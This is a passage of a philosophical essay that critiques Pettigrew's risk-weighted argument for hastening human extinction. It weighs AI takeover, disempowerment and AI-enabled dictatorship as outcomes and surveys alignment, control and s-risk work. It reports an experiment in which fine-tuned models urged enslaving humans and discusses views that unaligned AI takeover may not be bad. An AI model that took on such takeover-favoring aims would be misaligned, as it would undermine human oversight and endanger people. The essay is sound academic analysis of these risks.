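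Pettigrew tests the result by changing several numbers. For any k of 1.5 or more, making extinction more likely is still the preferred option whatever the starting probability of extinction. This is true for both the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century and the 1 in 50 that Metaculus users gave in August 2022. The result also holds when the donation changes the probability of extinction by anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100.

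These two checks are less reassuring than they sound, because they could hardly have failed once we fixed p and s. When the probability of extinction falls, the probabilities of the other futures rise in fixed proportions. A larger donation or a different starting risk therefore increases or decreases the gain from the long happy future and the loss from the long miserable one together, and hardly affects which is larger.

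The published version also argues that someone who is unsure of the probabilities, and uses a range of them instead of a single set, should reach the same verdict. Its reason is that the result holds across a wide range. But the conclusion follows only if every set of probabilities she takes seriously gives that verdict. If one set puts the long happy future at 30%, the sets won't all give a moderately risk-averse person the same verdict.

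Pettigrew does find a weakness in his other check on the probabilities. Charities that try to prevent extinction may also spend money on making the future better if humanity survives. He models this by making the long happy future twice as likely, and the long miserable future n times less likely, relative to the middling one. At k = 1.5, prevention moves ahead almost as soon as n rises above 1. At k = 1.7, n must be nearly 5, and at k = 2 even n = 9 isn't enough.

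In this test, though, the charity that makes extinction more likely also spends money on improving the future, with equal success. That is fair for comparing the two charities, but someone deciding whether to fund AI safety needs to compare it with doing nothing, and a much smaller improvement is then enough. Suppose the donation in the original model also lowers the probability of the long miserable future by one hundred-thousandth of its value, roughly undoing the increase that comes from preventing extinction. At k = 1.5 this is worth about 15 million units, which more than offsets the loss of 8.9 million. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) make the related objection that working directly on the threats that could make the future miserable may serve a risk-averse donor better than bringing about extinction.

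### How good is the middling future?

None of these checks varies only the value of the middling future. This is a serious omission because the middling future has a probability of about 99% and the model gives it very little value. Its 10¹¹ units equal ten years of excellent life for ten billion people. If such a future lasted the full billion years, an average year of life in it would be worth one hundred-millionth of an excellent year, so the good in people's lives would barely outweigh the bad.

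An earlier draft of the argument, Pettigrew's (2022) *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, suggests a much higher figure. In one of its middling futures, humanity survives for a thousand years, with people as happy as in the long happy future, and then goes extinct. With ten billion people alive at a time, that comes to 10¹³ units. If we put 10¹³ into the model and change nothing else, prevention raises REU by about 139 million units at k = 1.5 and about 178 million at k = 2. The reversal disappears, and the more risk-averse of these two people now has the stronger reason to prevent extinction.

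The middling future could be less good than this and prevention would still come out ahead. It needs to be worth only about 7 × 10¹¹ units at k = 1.5, or about 10¹² units at k = 2. The second figure equals the value of a century of excellent life for ten billion people, or of a thousand years of life a tenth as good for the same number of people.

At k = 2, the long happy future has almost no weight, so the choice depends on the other two ways humanity might survive. The figure of 10¹² is the badness of the long miserable future multiplied by its probability, 10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁷. If the middling future is worth more than that, a risk-averse person should regard survival as a good bet, because survival will almost certainly bring something decent.

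A defender of the argument can reply by assuming that the long miserable future is worse or more likely. If humanity might spread through space and suffer on a far larger scale, a middling future on Earth won't compensate for a 1 in 10 million chance of that. This reply is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on the probability of that future multiplied by its badness, and nobody knows how to estimate either number. It also depends on whether middling futures could spread through space too. But if the long miserable future is a thousand times less likely than Pettigrew assumes, even his very modest middling future outweighs it, and no plausible amount of risk aversion restores his conclusion.

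### Other accounts of what is valuable

Totalism counts only welfare, and the model includes only human welfare. Pettigrew considers whether a different view of what makes the future good would avoid the conclusion.

Counting animals and possible digital minds doesn't strengthen the case for reducing extinction risk. More beings could flourish in the long happy future, but more could suffer in the long miserable one, and multiplying every utility by the same number leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Counting them may even weaken the case. Pettigrew points out that average human well-being has risen over the past few centuries while the well-being of livestock has collapsed and their numbers have grown enormously, so progress for humans doesn't guarantee progress for other beings.

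The argument is stronger if, as some people think, pain can be worse than any pleasure is good. The earlier draft notes that even expected utility might then favor extinction. In the model above, that would require the long miserable future to be about 100 times as bad as the long happy one is good. If it is only ten times as bad, the tipping point falls from 1.4 to 1.2, so the argument works for people who are less risk-averse.

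A more promising idea is that some things, such as art, science and philosophy, are good in themselves, beyond the pleasure anyone takes in them. A flourishing civilization would produce many of these goods and a miserable one would lack them, so they would make the long happy future better without making the long miserable one worse. Pettigrew agrees that this could justify preventing extinction if the goods were valuable enough. At k = 1.5 they would have to multiply the value of the long happy future by about 2.5, and at k = 1.6 by about 8.5. (He seems to have read these figures from a graph, and solving the formula gives about 2.9 and 9.) At k = 2 the factor is about 900, which is hard to believe.

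But the long happy future is probably not the only one that would contain art and science. The present world contains plenty of both, and it is mediocre at best by the model's standards. Because the middling future is so likely, adding the same goods to it has a large effect on the calculation. At k = 2, they need to add only about 9 × 10¹¹ units there to change the result, less than a ten-millionth of the value of the long happy future. The appeal to higher goods is therefore much stronger than Pettigrew's test suggests.

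Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the view that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to try to sustain humanity. Pettigrew replies that we value human beings for what they can do, such as making art or caring for one another. In the long miserable future they never do those things, so their existence adds nothing. If human cruelty causes the misery, that may even make the future worse.

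Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to this family of views more generally. Fanciullo thinks extinction is clearly better than an endless series of generations whose lives are all miserable, and that only an extreme theory could imply that humanity's value outweighs so much suffering.

That seems right, but a defender of prevention doesn't need humanity's value to outweigh the suffering. Suppose humanity's survival adds the same extra value to all three futures in which humanity survives. At k = 2, about 9 × 10¹¹ units is again enough to put prevention ahead. This hardly improves the long miserable future, which remains far worse than extinction. The extra value matters mainly because it also improves the middling future, and prevention raises the probability of that future ten million times as much as it raises the probability of the long miserable one.

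Fanciullo's other objection, which is harder to avoid, starts with a future in which every life is just barely not worth living. Those lives are then replaced one at a time with lives just barely worth living. If only welfare matters, survival becomes better than extinction when total welfare rises above zero. If humanity's existence has extra value, survival can be better while total welfare is still negative, so the extra value makes up for lives that are bad for the people who live them. Fanciullo argues that defenders of this extra value can escape the objection only by placing arbitrary limits on when it counts.

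If humanity has as much value in itself as this reply needs, a billion years of lives that are each worse than nothing, by one hundred-millionth of the amount by which an excellent life is better than nothing, would be better than extinction. That is a real but small drawback, and many people who already believe that humanity has value in itself could probably accept it. A strict totalist can't use the reply at all, since it abandons the view that only welfare counts.

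Two further replies appeal to what people want. One is that nearly everyone would prefer humanity to continue, so ending it might frustrate their wishes. The other is that past generations made sacrifices on the understanding that humanity would continue, so ending it might wrong them. Pettigrew answers that people want humanity to continue in a way that is good on balance, and that nobody made sacrifices for a universally miserable future.

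This answer would be convincing if extinction were the only alternative to misery, but in the model only about one ten-millionth of the probability that moves to extinction comes from the long miserable future. Nearly all of the rest comes from the middling future, which is better than extinction and which past generations might well have been content with. A duty to past generations could still forbid anyone to end humanity, but it would not by itself give a risk-averse donor a reason to spend money on preventing extinction, since doing nothing would also respect the duty.

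## How AI catastrophe ranks among possible futures

In Pettigrew's argument, the alternative to preventing extinction is a donation to the imaginary Quiet End Foundation, which works towards "a peaceful, painless end to humanity". Nothing good or bad happens after a quiet end, so a cautious person can treat extinction as a safe option, worth almost exactly zero. An AI catastrophe would not be safe in this sense, because AIs that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and might do a great deal of good or harm. AIs might also take control without killing everyone, or a few people might use them to seize power.

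### What an AI catastrophe could leave behind

The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists human extinction, human disempowerment and AI-enabled dictatorship as separate catastrophes. A totalist needs to divide these further, because total welfare also depends on what happens after humans die out or lose control.

| Outcome | Total welfare | What a risk-averse totalist would want |
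|---|---|---|
| Extinction, then nothing of value | About zero | To prevent it, unless survival brings too much risk of a miserable future |
| Extinction, then a flourishing AI civilization | Possibly as high as in a good human future | To prevent the deaths, but with little long-run reason to |
| Extinction, then AIs that feel nothing | About zero | The same as if nothing came after |
| Extinction, then vast numbers of suffering AIs | Far below zero | To prevent it before almost anything else |
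| Humans survive without control | Anywhere from very good to very bad | To make cruel or careless AIs less likely, and to keep control if human rule is the safer bet |
| A few people rule permanently with the help of AI | Anywhere from fairly good to very bad | To prevent it, above all if the rulers might be cruel |

The second row is the most controversial. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that most other extinction risks would end civilization, whereas after an AI takeover civilization would continue under AI control. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* adds that a totalist has no reason to care whether AIs share human preferences. Whether they would be conscious, or would create other conscious beings, matters much more. On this view, takeover by unaligned AIs isn't clearly bad on average.

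A risk-averse person who accepts this still has a reason to prevent a takeover, because we know so little about what such AIs would want. Suppose a future under human control is certain to be worth 40, while a future under AI control has a 70% chance of being worth 100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100. Both are worth 40 on average. But with the risk function r(x) = x², the AI future is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2. The argument depends on human futures being more predictable than AI futures, which is far from obvious.

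Whether some humans survive an AI takeover matters less to a totalist than we might expect. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives rough guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, the chance of human extinction is about 25% and about half of the people now alive would die on average. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a slight preference for our survival might be enough for them to spare us. The notes put the chance that the AIs would have at least a slight preference at about 85%, while one reader replied that it was no more than 10–15%. But if humans get only a billionth of the resources, the total value of the future depends mostly on what the AIs do with the rest.

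AIs that took control of the future might do nothing valuable with it. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an AI that conserves humans as we have conserved giant pandas, in a future otherwise worth almost nothing. Or the AIs might leave people a flourishing society on Earth. If ten billion people lived there for a billion years, that would be as good as Pettigrew's long happy future. So humans could lose control of nearly everything outside the Earth and still reach his best outcome.

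This affects which estimates we can put into a model like his. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people at a 2026 summit estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25%. One of them put extinction itself below 10% and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. If we entered the whole 25% as a quiet end, we would get both the probability and the value wrong.

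Permanent rule by a few people could also turn out in very different ways. A selfish ruler might waste most of the future's potential and still leave billions of people comfortable. But in Pettigrew's example of how the long miserable future could come about, a small oligarchy enslaves nearly everyone else. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, leans towards the view in its title. It argues that people who seize power are likely to be crueler than average, and that humans are more likely than AIs to be sadistic or seek revenge. However, an AI takeover would be evidence that attempts to give the AIs good values had failed, and AI values could vary more widely than human ones.

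Another concern in the note is that training on automated tasks will produce AIs that care mostly about getting things done and would therefore leave the future mostly without value. If that is the typical bad AI outcome and deliberate cruelty is the typical bad human one, a risk-averse totalist has more reason than an expected-utility maximizer to fear human rulers. If a dictator had the same 70% chance of producing a future worth 100 and 30% chance of one worth −100, an expected-utility maximizer would prefer the dictator to an empty future run by AIs, while a totalist with k = 2 would prefer the empty future.

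### Two objections to hastening extinction

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh grant, for the sake of argument, that a risk-averse totalist should care most about avoiding a long, miserable future. They deny that this is a reason to hasten extinction.

Their first objection is that we could instead try to prevent whatever might make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. Suppose prevention would reduce the probability of a long miserable future by as much as a project to hasten extinction would. Prevention shifts that probability to a middling or happy future, while hastening extinction shifts it to extinction, which is worse than either. Prevention therefore stochastically dominates hastening extinction, and everyone should prefer it whatever their attitude to risk.

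Extinction is also a poor way to avoid misery. To halve the chance of the long miserable future in Pettigrew's model, a donor would have to raise the chance of extinction from 1% to about 50%, which would also halve the chance of every better future.

The dominance argument requires the two reductions to be equal, which a defender of hastening extinction could deny. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that threats such as totalitarianism are hard to eliminate because they can return, whereas extinction is permanent. Extinction might therefore provide more protection for the same money. Nobody has good evidence either way about a future with a probability of 1 in 10 million.

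Their second objection, that trying to hasten extinction could backfire, is harder to answer. People want children and sex, so humanity is very unlikely to die out voluntarily. Even Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, concedes that it would succeed only if everyone complied and there were no accidents. The realistic ways to hasten extinction are violent or reckless, such as burning fossil fuels as fast as possible, building worse weapons or rushing towards dangerous AI. Any of these could fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors in a worse world. AI in particular might disempower humanity without ending it.

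Even a tiny chance of such failures would defeat Pettigrew's argument. At k = 1.5, making extinction more likely by 1 in 100,000 raises REU by about 8.9 million units. Any extra chance of the long miserable future lowers REU by that chance multiplied by 1.5 × 10¹⁹ units, so an extra chance of about 6 in 10 trillion cancels the whole gain. The plan therefore lowers REU if it produces a long miserable future even once for every 17 million times it produces extinction (11 million at k = 2), and nobody can be that confident about what an AI takeover would lead to.

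The same point changes the case for preventing a takeover. Let m be the chance that a takeover leads to a long miserable future, whether for humans, AIs or both, and let h be the chance of such a future if humans keep control. If we lower the chance of a takeover by d, the chance of a long miserable future changes by

d × (h − m)

Pettigrew's argument for letting extinction happen depends on prevention making a future of misery slightly more likely. This is always true if no AI civilization would follow extinction, because the chance of misery would then be zero. But if misery is more likely after an AI takeover than under human control, preventing the takeover makes misery less likely. If human control also gives a better chance of reaching every higher level of value, prevention is better at any attitude to risk, and Pettigrew's argument doesn't carry over to AI.

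In Pettigrew's model, h is only about 1 in 10 million, and putting m below that would be rash. But his figure for h could be much too low for a world in which dictators have advanced AI. To know whether AI safety makes the worst futures less likely, a risk-averse totalist has to compare m with h, and we have only rough arguments about which is larger.

### When having more options looks worse

A common reason for delaying extinction is that humanity could use the time to learn more or to become able to prevent disasters elsewhere in the universe. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use an imaginary case to show that REU can undermine this reason.

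There are two inhabited planets, ours and a neighbor. There is a 70% chance that all civilizations become utopias and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and a dead planet 0. With r(x) = x², letting one civilization continue is worth −2, as in the example above, so a risk-averse person would rather end it. Humanity can go extinct now or wait to see whether it develops the technology to reach the other planet and prevent civilization there too. The technology has a 50% chance of working.

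If humanity goes extinct now, the other planet's future is still a gamble:

−100 + r(0.7) × 200 = −2

If humanity waits, there is a 15% chance that the technology fails and the other planet becomes a dystopia, a 50% chance that both planets end up dead, and a 35% chance that the technology fails and the other planet becomes a utopia:

−100 + r(0.85) × 100 + r(0.35) × 100 = −15.5

So REU favors going extinct now. This is odd, because the person values waiting at −15.5, which is worse than either of the two equally likely situations it can lead to. If the technology fails, she faces the same gamble as before, worth −2, and if it works, she gets 0.

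This happens because REU weights outcomes by rank. Waiting halves the probabilities of both utopia and dystopia and gives the remaining probability to a dead planet, which ranks between them. The weight on utopia falls by three quarters, from 0.49 to about 0.12, while the weight on dystopia falls only from 0.51 to about 0.28.

The result also depends on whether the person expects to use the technology if it works. If she could commit now to leaving the other planet alone, waiting would also be worth −2. She would then lose nothing by waiting, but she would give up any benefit from the new technology.

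Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good reason to reject REU. They conclude that wanting to avoid great suffering and wanting to avoid great risks are different concerns, since only the first reliably supports waiting until we can prevent suffering elsewhere. The case is far from any real decision, but people often defend slowing AI down by saying that it keeps our options open. Someone who uses REU can't assume that extra options are worth having without checking what she would do with them.

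### Which futures AI spending makes more likely

"AI safety" covers projects that affect very different outcomes. To compare them, suppose a good future is worth 100, an empty one 0 and a miserable one −100. The table gives the value of moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another, first in expected utility and then in REU with k = 2.

| Where the probability moves | Hopeful outlook: 90% good, 9% empty, 1% miserable | Mixed outlook: 50% good, 40% empty, 10% miserable | Gloomy outlook: 20% good, 50% empty, 30% miserable |
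|---|---|---|---|
| From empty to good | 1.00 / 1.81 | 1.00 / 1.01 | 1.00 / 0.41 |
| From miserable to empty | 1.00 / 1.99 | 1.00 / 1.81 | 1.00 / 1.41 |
| From miserable to good | 2.00 / 3.80 | 2.00 / 2.82 | 2.00 / 1.82 |
| From empty to the other two, in proportion to their probabilities | 0.98 / 1.77 | 0.67 / 0.54 | −0.20 / −0.67 |

If the outlook is hopeful, risk aversion raises the value of all this work by similar proportions, so it hardly changes the priorities. If the outlook is gloomy, risk aversion makes turning a miserable future into an empty one more than three times as valuable as turning an empty future into a good one, although the two have equal expected utility. The work in the last row, which keeps humanity in existence without affecting what kind of future it has, can do harm if the outlook is bad enough.

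**Technical alignment.** Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) distinguishes control (making AIs unable to do harm) from corrigibility (making them willing to accept human correction). Both make a takeover less likely. If the alternative is an empty future, their value lies between the first row and the last, depending on what humans do with the power they keep, since an obedient AI would also obey a cruel ruler.

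The third approach is value alignment, which means giving AIs good aims. It could help even if AIs take over, because their aims would determine whether they fill space with something worthless, with torture or with a flourishing civilization. A risk-averse totalist who thinks a takeover is likely should therefore put more weight on value alignment. But partial success can be dangerous. In what researchers call a near miss, an AI with a distorted concern for humans might create suffering where an indifferent one would create nothing.

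These approaches may all be inadequate if humans lose influence gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this could happen without any AI trying to seize power, as machines replace people in work, government and culture. Aligning each system with its developers' intentions wouldn't prevent this loss of influence.

Some researchers work directly on preventing the worst outcomes, those with vast suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued that the risk of astronomical suffering from superintelligence was comparable to the risk of extinction in both severity and probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk now has one research program on AIs that would deliberately create suffering and another on preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs. Its researchers contributed to an experiment in which training language models to write insecure code also made them produce malicious advice and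 statements that AI should enslave humans. This shows that training can produce harmful behavior nobody intended, but it is weak evidence that a powerful AI would aim to cause suffering on a vast scale.

This work mostly belongs in the second row of the table, so risk aversion strengthens the case for it more than the case for ordinary alignment work. The center's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also suggests that narrowly targeted projects may be safer than broad ones, because they change fewer other things about the future.

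**Misuse and concentration of power.** Forethought's proposals include training AIs to refuse to help with coups, testing them for secret loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers. If the likely alternative to a cruel dictatorship is a good future, this work belongs in the third row, which has the highest values in the table. If dictators would merely be wasteful, it is closer to the first row. The AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 wanted more effort here than on anything else on their list of risks. This work scored an average of +0.78 on a scale from −2 to +2, compared with −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. One critic noted that the organizers had chosen an audience with similar views and recommended readings that argued for this priority.

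**The welfare of digital minds.** AIs may be able to suffer, and there could be a great many of them. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts and asked them to assume that the first conscious AI appears by 2040. The median estimate was that within five years of that, digital minds would have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. The experts disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good. So for a totalist, a future in which humans keep control and flourish could still have negative total welfare.

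Risk aversion makes protecting these minds more urgent, but protecting them can conflict with alignment work. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a company that makes an AI suffer to test whether its alignment is robust. Conversely, Forethought warns that giving AIs too many rights too early could make humans more likely to lose control.

**Making good futures better.** Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) considers a case in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but the future if we survive is only 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2% of the best possible value, while making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 72%, or 36 times as much. With k = 2, the gains become 3.6% and 57.6%, and the ratio falls to 16. Risk aversion raises the relative value of guaranteeing survival because improving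 the future adds value only if we survive.

That calculation treats the 10% as certain. If it is instead an average, with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of one worth nothing, the ratio rises to 176. Survival alone then gives only a 10% chance of the best future, and a cautious person would much rather raise that chance than the chance of survival.

Slowing AI down could affect all of these outcomes at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is about five times as likely this century if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. They also give a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten biggest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, they expect the number of authoritarian states in the top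 ten to stay about the same. These forecasts compare different possible worlds, and a donor who funds a campaign to slow AI down can't expect to move us from one to another.

The method of slowing down matters too. Forethought warns that letting one country or project get far enough ahead to pause safely could create a single, extremely powerful organization, making autocracy more likely. A risk-averse totalist who thinks an AI takeover would be the worst outcome might accept that danger, but one who fears a permanent dictatorship more should prefer a slowdown that several countries agree on and enforce together, even if it is harder to achieve.

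## Whose attitude to risk should govern choices for future people

Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction applies only to people who are at least moderately risk-averse, because REU lets each person use her own risk function. A donor who maximizes expected value can ignore it unless she has to use the risk attitudes of the people her choices affect, most of whom will live in the future. If we must be cautious on their behalf, the conclusions of outcome risk aversion apply to everyone, including people who like to gamble. That would strengthen the case for AI safety if extinction is the worst outcome, but could reverse it if a long miserable future is likely enough.

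### Buchak's Risk Principle

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) defends a rule she calls the Risk Principle. Under this rule, anyone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume that the person is as cautious as a reasonable person can be.

Her reason is that we should choose for others in a way that nobody could fault us for. Suppose you drive a carpool and the rear seatbelts are broken. You need everyone's permission to drive them without belts, but you can stop to fix the belts and arrive late without asking, even if all your passengers would rather have taken the chance. Tastes differ from attitudes to risk because no taste is the default. If you don't know whether a friend prefers chocolate or vanilla ice cream, you can pick either on the slightest evidence.

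A passenger who would have accepted the risk could also complain that you were too timid. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why this complaint counts for less, and she relies on the principle's fit with how we already treat each other. Some evidence on that fit comes from an experiment in *Preference Aggregation in Social Choice Under Risk* (Ballyk 2025), in which people made risky choices that affected both themselves and someone else. Over a third were willing to accommodate the other person's attitude to risk, which is a lot of people, but fewer than we would expect if deference were a settled practice. Buchak (2026) has since argued in a conference talk that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people. This might explain the asymmetry, since many of us think that the worse off have stronger claims.

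Buchak tentatively suggests that a reasonable person can care about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. This means r(½) = 1/6, or k of about 2.6. Someone this cautious would value a 50% chance of 100 new bird species about as much as 17 species for certain. Buchak says that most people are far less cautious.

Her main example is climate policy. An "industrious" policy carries a 5% chance of six degrees of warming, which would be worth −10,000 to future people and −1,000 to present people, and otherwise gives everyone 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance of that warming to 1%, but otherwise gives everyone 0.

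| Who is affected, and how we value it | Industrious policy | Precautionary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Present people, expected utility | 425 | −10 |
| Future people, expected utility | −25 | −100 |
| Future people, REU with k = 2.5 | −764 | −248 |

If future people were risk-neutral, both they and present people would prefer the industrious policy. If we must assume that future people are very cautious, they prefer precaution by 516 units each, more than the 435 by which present people prefer industry. There are also at least as many future people as present people. Buchak concludes that when the largest effects of a decision fall on a large group of future people, we should make a very risk-averse choice.

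### The roped hikers and Pettigrew's second argument

Pettigrew supports a similar principle with an example of eight hikers roped together on a snow-covered mountain. The leader reaches a dangerous stretch where the rope won't protect them, and if she falls, she will drag everyone down and injure them badly. The weather forces her to decide before she can ask the others. She knows that they all care equally about reaching the summit and about avoiding injury, but three of them are cautious enough to want to go down, while the other five want to go on. Pettigrew thinks she should take the group down.

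Pettigrew takes this to show that cautious people deserve extra weight, but he thinks Buchak's principle goes too far. As he reads it, the principle forbids you to take a risk for an acquaintance if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that she would refuse it. He would instead weight each attitude she might have by how likely she is to have it, and then give the more cautious ones somewhat more weight. He treats groups the same way. He thinks it is reasonable to be cautious enough to oppose nuclear power, but that a government may still build nuclear plants if the vast majority think the benefits outweigh the dangers.

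Pettigrew also limits the principle to choices that might harm someone. If Budapest is sure to be a very good holiday and Bucharest will be either good or wonderful, you can choose Bucharest without wronging a cautious companion, since even the worst outcome is a good holiday. If who exists depends on how things turn out, he would combine the attitudes to risk within each possible population and then combine the results, giving extra weight to caution at both stages.

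To illustrate how attitudes could be combined, Pettigrew suggests taking a weighted average of everyone's risk functions. He gives no numbers for the hikers, but suppose the summit is worth 100, going down is worth 70 and a fall is worth 0, with an 80% chance of reaching the summit. The climb is then worth 80 to five risk-neutral hikers and 64 to three cautious hikers with k = 2. With equal weights, the average is 74, so the group should climb. To reach Pettigrew's verdict that they should go down, each cautious hiker has to count for nearly three times as much as each of the others.

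His second argument for hastening extinction keeps the first two premises of the original argument, that morality requires us to follow the correct decision theory and that this theory is REU. It changes the other two:

- In moral decisions you should use your own probabilities, moral utilities and a risk function that combines the attitudes of everyone your choice might affect, with extra weight for cautious people.
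- In our present situation, a person who does this gets a higher REU by making extinction more likely than by doing nothing or preventing it.

So everyone should want extinction sooner, whatever their own attitude to risk. To support the last premise, Pettigrew cites evidence that most people are risk-averse, and he expects this to remain true in each of the four futures in his model. He says the argument isn't definitive, but he hopes to have made its conclusion "pretty plausible".

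The last premise is probably false, though, if attitudes are combined the way Pettigrew suggests. Averaging people's risk functions gives the same result as averaging their REUs. In Pettigrew's model, preventing extinction is worth about +1,001 million units to a risk-neutral person and −18 million to someone with k = 2. If everyone has one of these two attitudes, the average favors prevention once risk-neutral people have about 2% of the total weight. Even if each risk-averse person counts three times as much as each risk-neutral person, the average favors prevention when about 5% of the population is risk-neutral. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore requires far more than a risk-averse majority.

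Pettigrew could instead average the values of k rather than the risk functions. A population that is half risk-neutral and half at k = 2 would then get k = 1.5, and the calculation would again favor making extinction more likely. The second argument therefore depends on a technical choice between ways of averaging, which Pettigrew leaves open. Buchak's original principle avoids this problem because it uses the most cautious reasonable attitude, but Pettigrew has good reasons for thinking that the principle is too strong.

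### Should we use other people's attitudes at all?

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, agrees with Buchak that choosing for others differs from choosing for yourself, but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that when other people's welfare is at stake, we should reject risk aversion and maximize expected welfare. In an earlier paper on splitting donations, *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences...* (2015), he allows that some short-term caution may be reasonable if it keeps a donor motivated to give.

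If Snowden is right, both of Pettigrew's arguments fail, and so does the claim that risk aversion gives us extra reason to insure against extinction. But his view also has the awkward implication that, with the numbers above, the leader should take three hikers up a dangerous slope they would have refused to climb.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the hikers case without risk functions. They suggest the leader should go down because she should avoid significant risks of harm to people who haven't consented. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile procedure on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk, and why you can give someone a raffle ticket instead of the equivalent in cash. Pettigrew needs a special restriction to harms to get the raffle right.

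The raffle is a better example than the medical procedure. Pettigrew could reply that a patient's agreement to a gamble is strong evidence that she is willing to take it. Buchak leaves open whether we need to know someone's attitude or have her consent. Still, the example of the hikers supports the Risk Principle much less if an ordinary rule about consent explains it equally well. That rule doesn't settle what to do about extinction, since people in a long miserable future wouldn't have consented to their suffering, and people alive now haven't consented to a quiet extinction.

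Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also consider two interpretations of a person's attitude to risk. It may be only her own judgment about how to pursue her goals when she is uncertain. In that case, they argue, we have little reason to adopt it when we make decisions that affect her interests, unless we are her legal proxy or elected representative. Alternatively, her attitude may reflect what is in her best interest, but they use an example to show that this interpretation leads to problems.

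Ann and Bob both prefer a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 98% chance of the same small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. They also both prefer a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. REU allows this combination. With r(x) = x², anyone will have both preferences if the large benefit is between 4 and 200 times as good as the small one. Now a government has to choose between two policies:

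| Policy | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann small, Bob large | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann small, Bob nothing |
| Second | Ann large, Bob small | Ann nothing, Bob small | Ann small, Bob nothing |

Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy. But whatever happens, the two policies produce the same benefits and differ at most in who gets which. An impartial government should therefore be indifferent between them, and it would struggle to justify making a third person worse off to bring about the first policy. If people's attitudes to risk reflect their best interests, though, the first policy is better for everyone affected. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the best way to resolve this conflict is to deny that these attitudes reflect people's interests, which removes one reason for deferring to the attitudes.

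Someone could instead deny that impartiality requires indifference here, because perhaps an impartial government should care about each person's prospects as well as the resulting pattern of benefits. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention this reply and find both ideas of impartiality plausible. But a totalist can't use it, because total welfare is the same under both policies in every column.

### When the choice determines who will exist

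Future people raise a further problem, because our choices affect who they will be and what attitudes they will have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that you can have either a child in your turbulent twenties or a different child in your stable thirties. The earlier child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up to be risk-averse. The later child is certain to have a satisfactory life and will grow up to enjoy risk.

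Suppose a very happy life is worth 100, a very unhappy one −100 and a satisfactory one 30. A risk-averse person with r(x) = x² values the earlier child's prospects at −50, while someone who enjoys risk, with r(x) = √x, values them at about 41. If you have the earlier child, that child's risk aversion implies that you should have waited. If you wait, the later child's enjoyment of risk implies that you shouldn't have, so either choice turns out to be wrong.

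An obvious solution is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if you took it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply with another case. You can live in a quiet suburb, where your child would be risk-averse, or in a busy city, where your child would enjoy risk. In either place the child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, but the suburb is slightly nicer for children. The proposed solution favors the city, because the city child would value the gamble at about 41 and the suburban child at about −50. You would then be choosing slightly worse prospects for your child because that child would enjoy risk.

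These cases make it hard to believe that deferring to the people we affect is the right general rule, but they weaken the argument about extinction less. Pettigrew says we shouldn't take a gamble that every population we might create would reject, and this seems right even if we have no rule for the other cases. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be risk-averse, and point out that the puzzles return if some are more cautious than others. But differences in caution change the verdict on extinction only if some populations fall above the tipping point and others below it. That could easily happen with the weighted average of risk functions, since a few percent more or fewer risk-neutral people would be enough.

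### Combining people or outcomes first

The most serious objection, from Mogensen (2024) in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, is that there are two ways to use people's risk attitudes in a choice that affects a group, and they can lead to different decisions. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applies a shared risk function to the totals. We could instead apply each person's risk function to her own prospects and then add up the results. The order makes no difference for risk-neutral people who agree on the probabilities and are certain to exist, but it can reverse the decision for risk-averse people.

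The working-paper version, Mogensen (2022), gives a simple example. Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5. We can leave things as they are or flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both people have the risk function r(x) = x². Total welfare is 10 if we don't flip the coin and 11 if we do, whichever way it lands, so Pettigrew's method favors flipping. But each person values the flip at only ¼ × 11 = 2.75. Summing their individual valuations gives 5.5 for flipping and 10 for not flipping.

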